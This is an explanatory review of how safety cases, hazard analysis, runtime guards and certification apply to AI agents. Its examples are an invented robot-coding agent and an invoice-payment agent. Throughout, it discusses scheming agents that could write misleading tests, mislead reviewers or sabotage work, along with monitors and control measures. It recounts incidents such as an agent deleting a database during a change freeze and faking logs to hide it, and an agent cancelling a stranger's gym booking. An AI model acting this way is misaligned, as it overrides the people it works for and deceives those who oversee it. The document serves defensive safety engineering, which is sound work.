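*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four researchers spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and the managers who would rely on those experts. RobotCorp already had a safety case for code written by people, so the researchers concentrated on the new risks from using the agent.

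Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. They divided this allowance among three sources of harm:

1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (the agent's mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

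"Scheming" here means that the agent secretly pursues a goal RobotCorp doesn't share. The researchers developed only the scheming branch and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. The sum is correct if every possible accident falls into exactly one branch. The researchers assigned accidents with mixed causes to the main cause, but they did not test this rule. They also did not explain why 1 in 10,000 was the right target.

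The scheming branch then splits in two, because the agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. The draft lets the first use the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the second. The researchers note that they had not yet set these allocations. Readers can catch this problem only because the researchers wrote the numbers down, and making such checks possible is a good part of the reason for having a safety case.

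### Following one branch to its evidence

The safety case for the robots' code relies mainly on RobotCorp checking every change before it enters the product, and on physical limits on the robot that apply regardless of what the software does. The checks must catch a specified share of harmful changes, even from an agent that codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole review procedure.

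One claim supporting the checks is that several automatic tools examine the code using different methods and run where the agent can't alter them. The evidence would include a measurement of whether the tools miss the same faults. The corresponding defeater is that the tools might share blind spots even though RobotCorp chose them to be different. Two tools that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same faults.

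The branch stops there because the researchers mark the measurement, like the rest of the evidence for the code checks, "to be gathered". They also changed the decision that the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would now decide whether to pay for building and testing the safeguards, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The example is therefore not evidence that a company can safely use a coding agent, though it shows the manager what to measure first.

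### Tests written by the agent

Coding agents often write tests along with the code, and engineers normally treat a passed test as evidence. Barrett and colleagues include the claim that nothing the agent writes while coding counts as evidence unless someone establishes it independently. The defeater they record against this claim is that the code checks are supported by tests that the agent itself wrote.

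Suppose a robot arm must stop when a person comes within one metre of its gripper. The agent misreads this as one metre from the arm's base and bases both the code and the test on that misreading. The test passes, but the arm can still hit someone standing beside the gripper. This could happen without any scheming. A scheming agent could leave out the test that would expose it.

More tests of this kind wouldn't help. RobotCorp could plant faults in the code to see whether the agent's tests catch them, but tests based on the wrong requirement might catch every planted fault and still miss the agent's misreading. It would do better to have an engineer write tests from the original requirement without seeing the agent's work. Barrett and colleagues propose a register that lists everything the agent has contributed to the safety evidence and names an independent check for each item. They also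 don't count any checking tool the agent helped to build towards the required variety.

### Joining the parts to the whole

The agent's code injures someone only if the agent writes a harmful change, the checks miss it, and the physical limits fail. With invented figures, suppose the agent makes one attempt, the checks miss 1 harmful change in 100, and the physical limits fail once in 1,000 times. The chance of injury is

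1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

This is within the allowance of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that makes ten attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury, four times the allowance. By the 3/*n* rule, RobotCorp would need to plant about 300 harmful changes and catch them all to show that its checks miss fewer than 1 in 100. The planted changes would have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own.

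RobotCorp can multiply these figures only if no single fault can defeat both safeguards. If the agent could raise the speed limit stored in the robot's safety controller, a single change might get past the checks and also disable the physical protection. The case therefore needs claims about how the parts connect, including a claim that the agent has no access to safety-critical settings. One of the 18 defeaters the researchers list is that different parts of the code checks could fail in the same way, which they rate as serious and still open.

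One proposal, Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, would automate this step by attaching machine-readable safety claims to each component and combining them by rule. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get a combined score of 0.6, the lower of the two, as a cautious estimate. That estimate is too high if a task succeeds only when both models are right, because the success rate is then 0.48 with independent errors and could be as low as 0.4. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has to know how the system uses its components.

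RobotCorp's claim also applies only to a stated model version, its supporting software and its permissions. After an update, the agent may propose changes but can't add them to the product until it passes the tests again. Switching the agent off doesn't affect code already in customers' robots, so the researchers rely on audits and recalls for those robots.

### Google's safety case for the model

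RobotCorp's team had hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5. Its central claim was that scheming by the model could not cause severe harm in use inside Google. Barrett and colleagues give three reasons why it didn't transfer:

- It assumed Google's own oversight, and a customer buys the model without the oversight.
- They read "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.
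- Google's researchers and outside reviewers had identified defeaters that nobody had resolved.

Barrett and colleagues want model developers to publish safety cases for the model as a component. These would include the conditions customers must meet, the known ways the model fails, and test results tied to a specific version. Chip makers already do much the same for car makers. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models are unable to cause harm, and cite the attack on Hugging Face.

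Google's case had another weakness. Google argued that a scheming model would need both stealth and an awareness of its situation to do serious harm. But Google did not first list the ways harm could occur, as safety engineers usually do, and check that each required both.

### Finding the hazards first

One method for making the list is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. It looks for harm that arises from bad decisions and missing information as well as from broken parts. Analysts work through four stages:

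1. They name the losses that people can't accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad circumstances.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders to each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions by asking how each order could create a hazard. Someone might fail to give it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
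4. They work out causal scenarios that explain why each of those might happen.

For the invoice agent, one loss is that the company's money reaches someone it doesn't owe. A hazard that could lead to it is a false account number in the supplier record. In the control structure, the agent requests payments, the payment program instructs the bank, and the finance manager can suspend all payments. Information comes back through bank confirmations and suppliers' emails. The third stage, applied to the manager's order to suspend payments, gives this table:

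| What goes wrong with the order | Result |
|---|---|
| The manager never gives it | Payments to the false account continue |
| The manager gives it when nothing is wrong | Genuine suppliers go unpaid |
| The manager gives it too late | The money has already gone |
| The suspension ends too soon | Payments resume before anyone corrects the account number |

The manager might act too late because a warning about the agent may have to pass through the agent itself. Suppose the real supplier emails to ask where its money is. The agent reads the company's mailbox, finds a completed payment in its records, and replies that the company has paid. Each component has done its job, but the manager never hears of the complaint. The company can fix this cheaply by giving suppliers a phone number that a person answers.

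The results can then structure the safety case. The company claims that it prevents each loss by preventing the hazards that lead to it, and supports this with evidence that it has dealt with each causal scenario. If the company later closes the phone line, the engineers can see which claim is no longer supported.

### What the method found at an AI company

In 2025 *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to an imagined AI company whose own research agent might leak confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same situation. The new analysis identified several causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit:

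- Managers might delay shutting the agent down after a suspected leak because they wanted to finish important research.
- Security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.
- The agent might persuade a human reviewer that suspicious work was harmless.
- Software might fail to clear the agent's memory, and nobody would have checked that it had worked.

The first two are failures of management, and more tests of the model would not have found them. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier researchers, who had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive. The demonstration followed one of 18 hazards in detail and did not examine a real company's arrangements. It also doesn't show how likely any of these failures is, because STPA produces no probabilities. Another systematic method might have found the same causes.

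The method also takes time and training. In a trial at Google, two engineers spent five months part-time using it to study the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the trial covered only ordinary software.

Barrett and colleagues found gaps in their own safety case by comparing it with British guidance on human insiders. They had paid little attention to the possibility that the agent might influence employees or help an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems.

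### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

In 2024, AI researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such cases to decide whether to deploy an AI system. It focused on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer could argue that its model was incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model was trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser judged it safe.

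They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three. Marie Buhl and colleagues, also in 2024, considered a wider range of hazards and acknowledged that there was still "little clarity" about what such safety cases would look like. Both groups justified the idea partly by pointing to the method's use in other industries.

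Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), two of whom were among the York researchers who tested language models in cars, think that this work uses the name "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that it relies mainly on tests at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, such decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read.

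Their own example covers two hazards: a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, they call for evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. They also criticise a proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

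Part of this disagreement is about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 papers did not rule out a broader approach. Clymer and colleagues wrote that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety over a system's whole life.

AI developers also rely on tests because they can't calculate how a change in training data will affect behaviour in every situation, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate how much more load a thicker wing spar will carry. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it. A customer such as RobotCorp sees almost none of the developer's decisions, so it has to rely on tests and its own safeguards.

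This defence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests. A record of a model's training can't predict everything the model will do, but the model can't change that record by behaving well during an evaluation. Feakins and colleagues are right to want both kinds of evidence, although neither yet supports the confidence people expect to have in an aircraft.

### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

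The UK's AI Security Institute once reasoned that capability evaluations were enough because existing models couldn't cause certain severe harms, but it expected to need different arguments for more capable models. In October 2025 Anthropic tried out such an argument in a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but "not completely negligible".

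Anthropic called the document a risk report because it was not claiming to have met a preset level of risk. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* described it as the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model", although Google DeepMind published its own for Gemini 2.5 in the same year. METR (2025), which reviewed the report externally, agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's report examined nine ways sabotage could happen, which is closer to the hazards-first approach than Google's case. But Anthropic had already released both models, so this report couldn't have influenced how it built them.

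Later reviews were more mixed. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR (2026) also said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its separate conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

The next report, in August, was 186 pages long and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that a trust helping to oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not done so when it appeared.

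The February dispute shows the method at its most useful, because Anthropic set out its reasoning in enough detail for an outsider to say which conclusion didn't follow. The dispute also shows the limits of voluntary practice, since Anthropic could publish a conclusion its reviewer thought unsupported.

### Paperwork written to persuade

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan, although the aircraft had a safety case. The official review has become the standard warning that safety cases can turn into paperwork. People who have to justify a system everybody already wants to use tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that they work as regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because the idea seems sensible.

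The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection in 2025. He thought companies were unlikely to produce safety cases that justified high confidence if powerful AI arrived soon, and worried that writing them would distort people's thinking. He would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his objection only if companies begin the case early and change their plans in response to it.

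A further problem is that an agent can help write the case for its own safety. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody understands the system they describe. They propose that the manager making the decision write down what they understand, what they are taking on trust, and whether any gaps matter. The manager's colleagues would then test this, for instance by planting an error in the safety case to see whether the manager finds it, or by asking the manager to predict what would happen if one of the safeguards proved unreliable. The researchers designed these tests but hadn't tried them on anyone.

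They also suggest asking whether a case is coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts or draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. In a related check on their own work, they found that one branch still used Google's argument that the model is unable to scheme, while another branch called that argument flawed. They plan to remove it.

Clymer and colleagues suggested a different remedy, in which reviewers consider a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have examined risk cases and rejected them. But they also note that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether a paid critic could improve a developer's case, and testing this would cost little.

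### The York "BIG argument"

Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, propose a structure that would give both traditions a place. They call it "balanced, integrated and grounded", or BIG. It links four arguments:

- an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk
- an argument about the whole system in its setting
- an argument about any model trained for a specific purpose
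- an argument about any general-purpose model

The kind of argument Clymer and colleagues describe fits the last of these. On this view, a general-purpose model may have capabilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding its behaviour during tests, but nobody can judge whether it is safe to use without knowing the setting.

One of their examples, a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, shows what they mean by linking the arguments. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug can cause dangerous changes in blood pressure. The original model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while doctors treating the same patients made them in 3%. The researchers changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for large changes, and retrained it. This reduced the figure to 8%, though someone would still have to argue that 8% was acceptable. The researchers had traced a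 hazard to the patient back to a decision about training, which is what Feakins and colleagues find missing from work on frontier models.

RobotCorp couldn't do this with Gemini 2.5, because Google controls the training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, apply the BIG argument to the use of general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. Habli and colleagues say work on safety arguments for general-purpose models is still at an early stage, and call for case studies of real systems.

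The structure does show that RobotCorp's case leaves out how the benefits and risks are distributed. The company gains faster software development, while the people working next to its robots bear most of the physical risk. Even if RobotCorp met the 1 in 10,000 target, an ethical argument would still have to explain why that is fair to those people and whether they had any say in it.

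## Runtime guards: limiting what an agent can do

RobotCorp's safety case relied partly on physical limits that hold regardless of what the robot's software does. An engineer can trust a speed limiter without knowing how a coding agent works. Similarly, a runtime guard is a separate mechanism that checks or limits an agent's actions while the agent runs, so the safety argument can rest mainly on the guard.

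Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out this strategy for AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In the dependability tradition, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the usual way.

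A runtime guard works best when it needs no AI of its own. A drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace, and an ordinary navigation system can track it and turn it back. A driverless car is harder to guard because detecting pedestrians usually takes AI. If the guard relies on the car's own perception system, it misses every pedestrian that the car misses. Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simpler guard works, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

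*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes this as pursuing "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", a contrast it credits to *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025). For the invoice agent, safe AI would be a model that never submits a payment to a fraudster, while safe use would be a payment system that blocks such a payment even when the model submits it.

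### From a proposed payment to a record

A guard for the invoice agent would work in four steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks to pay $4,800 to a certain account for a certain invoice. It can't send the money itself.
2. **Check.** The guard compares the request with stated limits, using records that the agent can't edit.
3. **Decision.** Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, list the options: allow the action, add further controls, ask the agent for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person, or fall back to a safe state. For a payment, the safe state is usually to hold the money.
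4. **Record.** The guard logs the request, the decision and the data behind it.

*Trident* (2026) describes a guard of this kind for an agent that pays a caterer. The guard takes the account number from a trusted vendor record and allows one payment, which uses up the permission. A hostile email may change what the agent asks for, but not the rules, which existed before anyone read it. When no rule covers a request, the guard asks the user. It doesn't ask a model to write a new rule, because the agent could then influence its own limits.

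Guards can also fail because of timing. According to *Token Budgets* (2026), several spending guards for AI agents check the budget only after a call has gone out, so each session can exceed its budget once. That is tolerable for a small computing charge but not for a bank transfer. Simultaneous requests can cause a similar failure. If $5,000 remains in the day's budget and the agent requests two $4,000 payments at once, both may pass if each check ignores the other request. The guard in *ToolFence* (2026) prevents this for permissions with a limited number of uses by checking each request and reserving one use in a single indivisible step. A payment guard could reserve money in the same way.

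### A guard is easier to certify than a model

The payment guard meets the conditions for relying on a test much better than the model does. It has one narrow job, and its input is a payee, an amount and an order number instead of free text. The company can test the same program it will use. That program stays the same when the provider replaces the model, and it can't detect a test and behave better. An examiner could read its code and try every boundary, such as payments of $4,999.99, $5,000 and $5,000.01.

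Test results also support longer forecasts when engineers understand the system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after 1,000 hours without a failure, testing alone supports only about an even chance of another 1,000. If engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same test run supports a forecast of about 10,000 hours.

But the examiner has to look beyond the guard's code. Winther and Fredriksen consider a system in which a monitor can switch control from an AI back to an older, trusted controller. The engineers must show that the monitor acts before the system becomes unsafe, that the older controller can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the controller fail. For the invoice agent, they would have to show that it cannot reach the bank without going through the guard.

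This part of the comparison with products holds up well. The drone standard ASTM F3269 already endorses guarding complex functions this way. A certificate for the payment guard could specify which payments the guard allows, but it would not cover the agent's other actions.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. In one benchmark, an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the ban appeared only in its instructions. When the enforceable requirements appeared only in instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks.

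A language model can help write the rules without taking part in the checks. *NOMOS* (2026) used 40 model calls to turn an airline's written policy into ten fixed rules, which then ran without a model. An alternative that asked a model to judge each important action made 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations. Agents completed about 47% of tasks with either method. The model may mistranslate a policy, but a person can read all ten rules before anyone relies on them.

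### Three guards on one payment

Suppose the invoice agent asks for a wrong payment on one invoice in 500. That makes 100 wrong requests in a year of 50,000 invoices. The company puts three guards between the agent and the bank, with these invented miss rates:

| Guard | What it stops | Wrong requests it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Payments above $5,000 without a manager's approval | 1 in 2 |
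| Approved-payee list | Payments to accounts outside the supplier record | 1 in 50 |
| Second check | Payments that don't match an order and the supplier's account | 1 in 20 |

If the misses are independent, the chance that a wrong request gets past all three is

1/2 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

The company would then make one wrong payment every 20 years.

But the payee list and the second check both read the supplier record. Suppose that in one wrong request out of 100, a fraudster has already got a false account number into the record and asks for less than $5,000. All three guards let the payment through. If *c* is the share of wrong requests with this shared cause, and *m* is the combined miss rate for the rest, then

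combined miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

With *c* at 1/100, the combined rate is at least 1/100, however small *m* is. The company should expect about one wrong payment a year, 20 times as many as before.

Testing each guard alone would not reveal the problem, because the payee list could still miss exactly 1 wrong request in 50, with half of those misses now due to the false record. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication naive because some situations defeat every safeguard at once, and they see no feasible way to establish by testing that failures are independent. Even checking the 1 in 2,000 figure directly would take about 6,000 realistic wrong requests with no miss, by the 3/*n* rule.

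Another program that reads the same record would add little, but a bank that compares the supplier's name with the name on the account uses different information. If that comparison stopped nine in ten payments caused by a false record, wrong payments would fall to about one every ten years.

The payment limit keeps most single losses below $5,000, although it looks like the weakest guard because it misses half of the wrong requests. *Token Budgets* recommends a similar outer limit for computing costs, set by the provider and separate from the agent's own software. The company could ask its bank for a daily limit, which would hold even if the payment program failed.

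### Three layers for a care-home robot

A wrong payment has to get past every one of those guards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes layers that guard against different dangers, so the failure of any one can make the system unsafe. Its example is a care-home robot. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan, which then passes through three layers:

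| Layer | What it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms and breaks no policy | Ask for clarification, or refuse |
| Operational | Whether present conditions are within the robot's operating conditions | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only within those conditions | Restrict the plan, call a person or move to a safe state |
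| Functional | The robot's movement, moment by moment | The operational layer's guarantee holds | No collision and no excessive force | Correct the movement or stop |

The user layer would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a lower speed for a dim corridor. If a resident steps into that corridor, the functional layer stops the robot. Reports also travel back up the layers, so the robot requests a new plan when furniture blocks the way in Room 18. If two layers set different limits, the stricter one applies.

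The paper gives the layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Their failure rates add up to 23%, so the robot is safe in at least 77% of jobs, however the failures are related. If they are independent, the figure is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 79%

It could be higher if the early layers remove plans that would cause trouble later. Suppose the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the plans that pass the first layer properly, and the functional layer on 96% of those that pass both. Then

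0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 86%

Even this would leave about one job in seven unsafe, which no care home should accept. The paper's numbers are meant only to show how the method works.

If two layers here tend to fail on the same jobs, fewer jobs go wrong in total than if they failed on different ones. Overlapping failures have the opposite effect on the payment guards, which back each other up, because harm gets through when they fail together.

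One of the paper's formulas needs correcting before anyone puts it in a certificate. The formula adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, which gives an upper bound on safety, not a lower bound as the paper states. The paper's own figures confirm this, since the formula gives 83.0% and the exact value is 82.6%. The 86% above differs because it comes from a second supposedly exact calculation with different inputs.

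The paper's boldest claim is that safe deployment requires all three layers. It first argues that the information to be checked becomes available at different times. The request exists before the robot does anything, the state of the corridor becomes known only when the robot looks, and the movement doesn't exist until the robot moves. This part of the argument is convincing, because no check can use information that isn't available yet.

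The further argument for three separate layers is weaker. The paper requires the check on the request to finish before the robot observes anything, because physical actions are often irreversible. But looking down a corridor is usually harmless, so one check after the robot looks and before it moves could replace the first two layers. The paper also counts a single component that checks at three different moments as three hidden layers, which makes its claim almost impossible to refute. A better practical argument for visible layers is that an auditor can measure each one separately.

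The right number of layers also depends on the job. A bank transfer has no movement to correct halfway, so the invoice agent has little use for the functional layer. A group of agents might need an extra layer to check messages between them, which the paper acknowledges its three layers don't do.

### Proof that the work was done

All these guards act before or during an action. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surrounding software should also check afterwards. Its proposed contract has a preventive side, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential side, which does not let a task be marked complete without proof.

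They distinguish hard evidence, which a fixed program can check against something outside the agent, from soft evidence, which depends on the agent's word. A record fetched from the bank, showing one payment of the right amount to the right account, is hard evidence, unlike the agent's statement that it has paid the supplier. For a software repair, they would require the changes to the files, the results of running the developers' own tests, and a record linking those results to the changes.

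Runtime guards and demands for evidence catch different failures. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Demanding evidence would have exposed the false report, but only a guard that acted before the deletion could have saved the database. Similarly, a bank record would show that the invoice agent had paid twice, but only after the money had gone.

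The log also needs protection. In their design, each entry carries a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry invalidates every later code. This reveals later tampering but not entries that were false from the start, like some of those from the attack on Hugging Face. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log.

Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 public incidents and judged that working guards could have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. This probably overstates what guards can do, because it is much easier to identify the missing rule after an accident than before one. They present the survey as evidence of a pattern, not as proof about each incident. Their finding about current practice is firmer. Of the 12 agent systems whose public documentation they examined, 11 recorded tool output, but only two had something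 like an evidence check before accepting finished work, and one of those was a benchmark.

They also argue that guards and evidence checks can be combined safely if the guards monitor separate kinds of events and the evidence checks are independent. The three payment guards all monitor the same payment, so the company would need the assume-guarantee rule instead.

### What workplaces already do about human error

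Companies have always had to run safe operations with unreliable people. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues at the research institute Battelle, 2025) applies that experience to AI. It matches each item in the "dirty dozen", a well-known list of twelve causes of human error, with a counterpart in AI agents. For example, the counterpart of fatigue is having more information than the agent can process. Distraction corresponds to input that draws the agent away from its policies, and pressure to putting speed ahead of accuracy.

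Safety specialists respond to human error with either a "person approach", which blames or retrains the individual, or a "system approach", which expects mistakes and changes the surroundings to limit the harm. Bellay and colleagues liken further model training to the person approach, and want more attention to the interface between the agent and the rest of the system. For example, an agent could make its requests in a restricted language that a program can check, or hand large reading tasks to a helper so that its safety instructions don't get lost among the documents.

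Many accounts departments already bar the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details from approving the payment, however honest the clerk is. The same division of duties suits the invoice agent.

The parallel has limits, and the paper is a short proposal without experiments. Bellay and colleagues themselves consider agents less stable than people. They warn that an agent may reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it repeatedly until one version seems acceptable. Software can make hundreds of these attempts in a few hours, far more than a clerk probably would, so a guard should count refusals and call a person after the first few.

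### What fixed rules miss

Lu and Bengio recount a case, reported by ABC News, in which an Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front, which moved the man from fourth place to third. He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't restore the booking.

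Listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else is safer than adding a rule against cancelling other people's reservations, which seems obvious in hindsight. For instance, the agent could be allowed to change only its owner's bookings. This is practical for a gym-booking or invoice agent, but for a general assistant the list soon becomes either very long or too vague to enforce.

Some requirements also need judgement. Even in narrow jobs, fixed rules couldn't enforce about a quarter of the requirements that Hong and colleagues studied. A better model helps with requirements that no rule can enforce. In one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore go too far when they urge engineers to stop trying to align AI models and to concentrate on using them safely. They also point out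 that an AI system can cause harm by working well, as when it helps a criminal find a weakness in someone's software.

**Permitted steps can add up to harm.** Bellay and colleagues call these "mosaic actions". If an invoice agent splits an $8,000 payment in two, each payment stays under the limit. The guard can stop this by keeping a running total for each order. It is much harder to detect that an agent read a confidential price list on Monday and used it in an email to a competitor on Friday, because the guard would also have to track where information goes.

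**There may be no safe state.** Holding a payment is usually safe, but a supplier left unpaid may stop delivering. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a company adding AI to a plant keep its old control system ready to take over. For the invoice company, the equivalent is keeping a few clerks who still process invoices by hand, though this reduces the savings that led it to buy the agent.

**A guard can make the agent less useful.** Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor rejects anything outside its rules, even when the AI has found a better solution than the rules allow. Where conditions change slowly, they would let the AI act and have the monitor step in only when the system nears a limit. A bank transfer happens too quickly for that. False alarms also add work. If the guard wrongly stops 2% of 50,000 invoices a year, a manager must review 1,000 of them and may start approving them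 without looking.

Good rules needn't reduce task completion. Hong and colleagues found that fixed guards left it unchanged or improved it, perhaps because a blocked agent learns what was wrong and tries a permitted action. But the jobs they tested were narrow and had clear rules.

### When the guard is also an AI

Some checks, such as whether a friendly reply to a supplier reveals what a rival charges, need a guard that understands language.

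Lu and Bengio propose using an AI "Predictor" that forecasts the consequences of an action but has no goals of its own. Its training would reward accurate forecasts regardless of their effects in the world, so it should have no incentive to steer people towards a particular outcome. Other software would compare its forecasts with fixed thresholds and decide whether to allow the action. This might make the guard more honest, but someone would still have to show that its forecasts were accurate in the cases that matter, using much the same tests as for any other model.

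Nuclear power stations suggest a way to use a guard that nobody can fully assure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a normal control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a simpler shutdown system on which the main safety claim rests. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety case doesn't depend on it.

The invoice company could use an AI reviewer in the same way, to pick out suspicious invoices before they reach the payment program. If the reviewer missed one, the program would still block payment to any account that wasn't on the list. The company has no equally simple backup for the reply to the supplier. It could have a person read every message, or accept whatever error rate the AI reviewer has.

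## Proposals to certify AI agents and the companies that make them

A company buying an AI agent to handle invoices can't easily tell which vendors have built good safeguards and which only advertise them. A certificate could help. Some proposals would certify the agent itself, others would certify the results it produces, and a third group would supervise the company that makes the model.

### How independently an agent may run

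An autonomy certificate states the highest level of independence at which an agent may operate. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How this might work with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk pays the bills and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
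| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but regularly asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or a payment needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and staff can only read the log or switch it off |

The invoice agent is at level 4 because it asks the finance manager about anything above $5,000. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A company can make a very capable agent ask before every step, so it can reduce the risk without waiting for a better model.

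To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent never exceeds the stated level of autonomy. An outside body, such as a government institute or a private company, would then run its own tests. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool, although a minor change might need only a quick review. Other agents could also read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

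To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it work alone. If it fell short of a pass mark, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. The result depends heavily on the test tasks. Suppose the pass mark is 95% of invoices handled correctly, and 3% of the test invoices are above $5,000. With nobody to approve payments, the agent could leave those invoices unpaid, score 97% and count as level 5, though its maker designed it for level 4. Because the procedure measures how much help an agent needs, and a certificate is supposed to limit how much freedom it takes, an examiner would also have to check that the agent never pays a large invoice without asking.

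A lower autonomy level doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" by users as an unsolved problem, and a certificate for the agent can't show whether users read what they approve.

### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, would certify what an agent may do as well as how independently it does it. Their "operational envelope" resembles a driverless car's operating conditions. It has five elements, which could look like this for the invoice agent:

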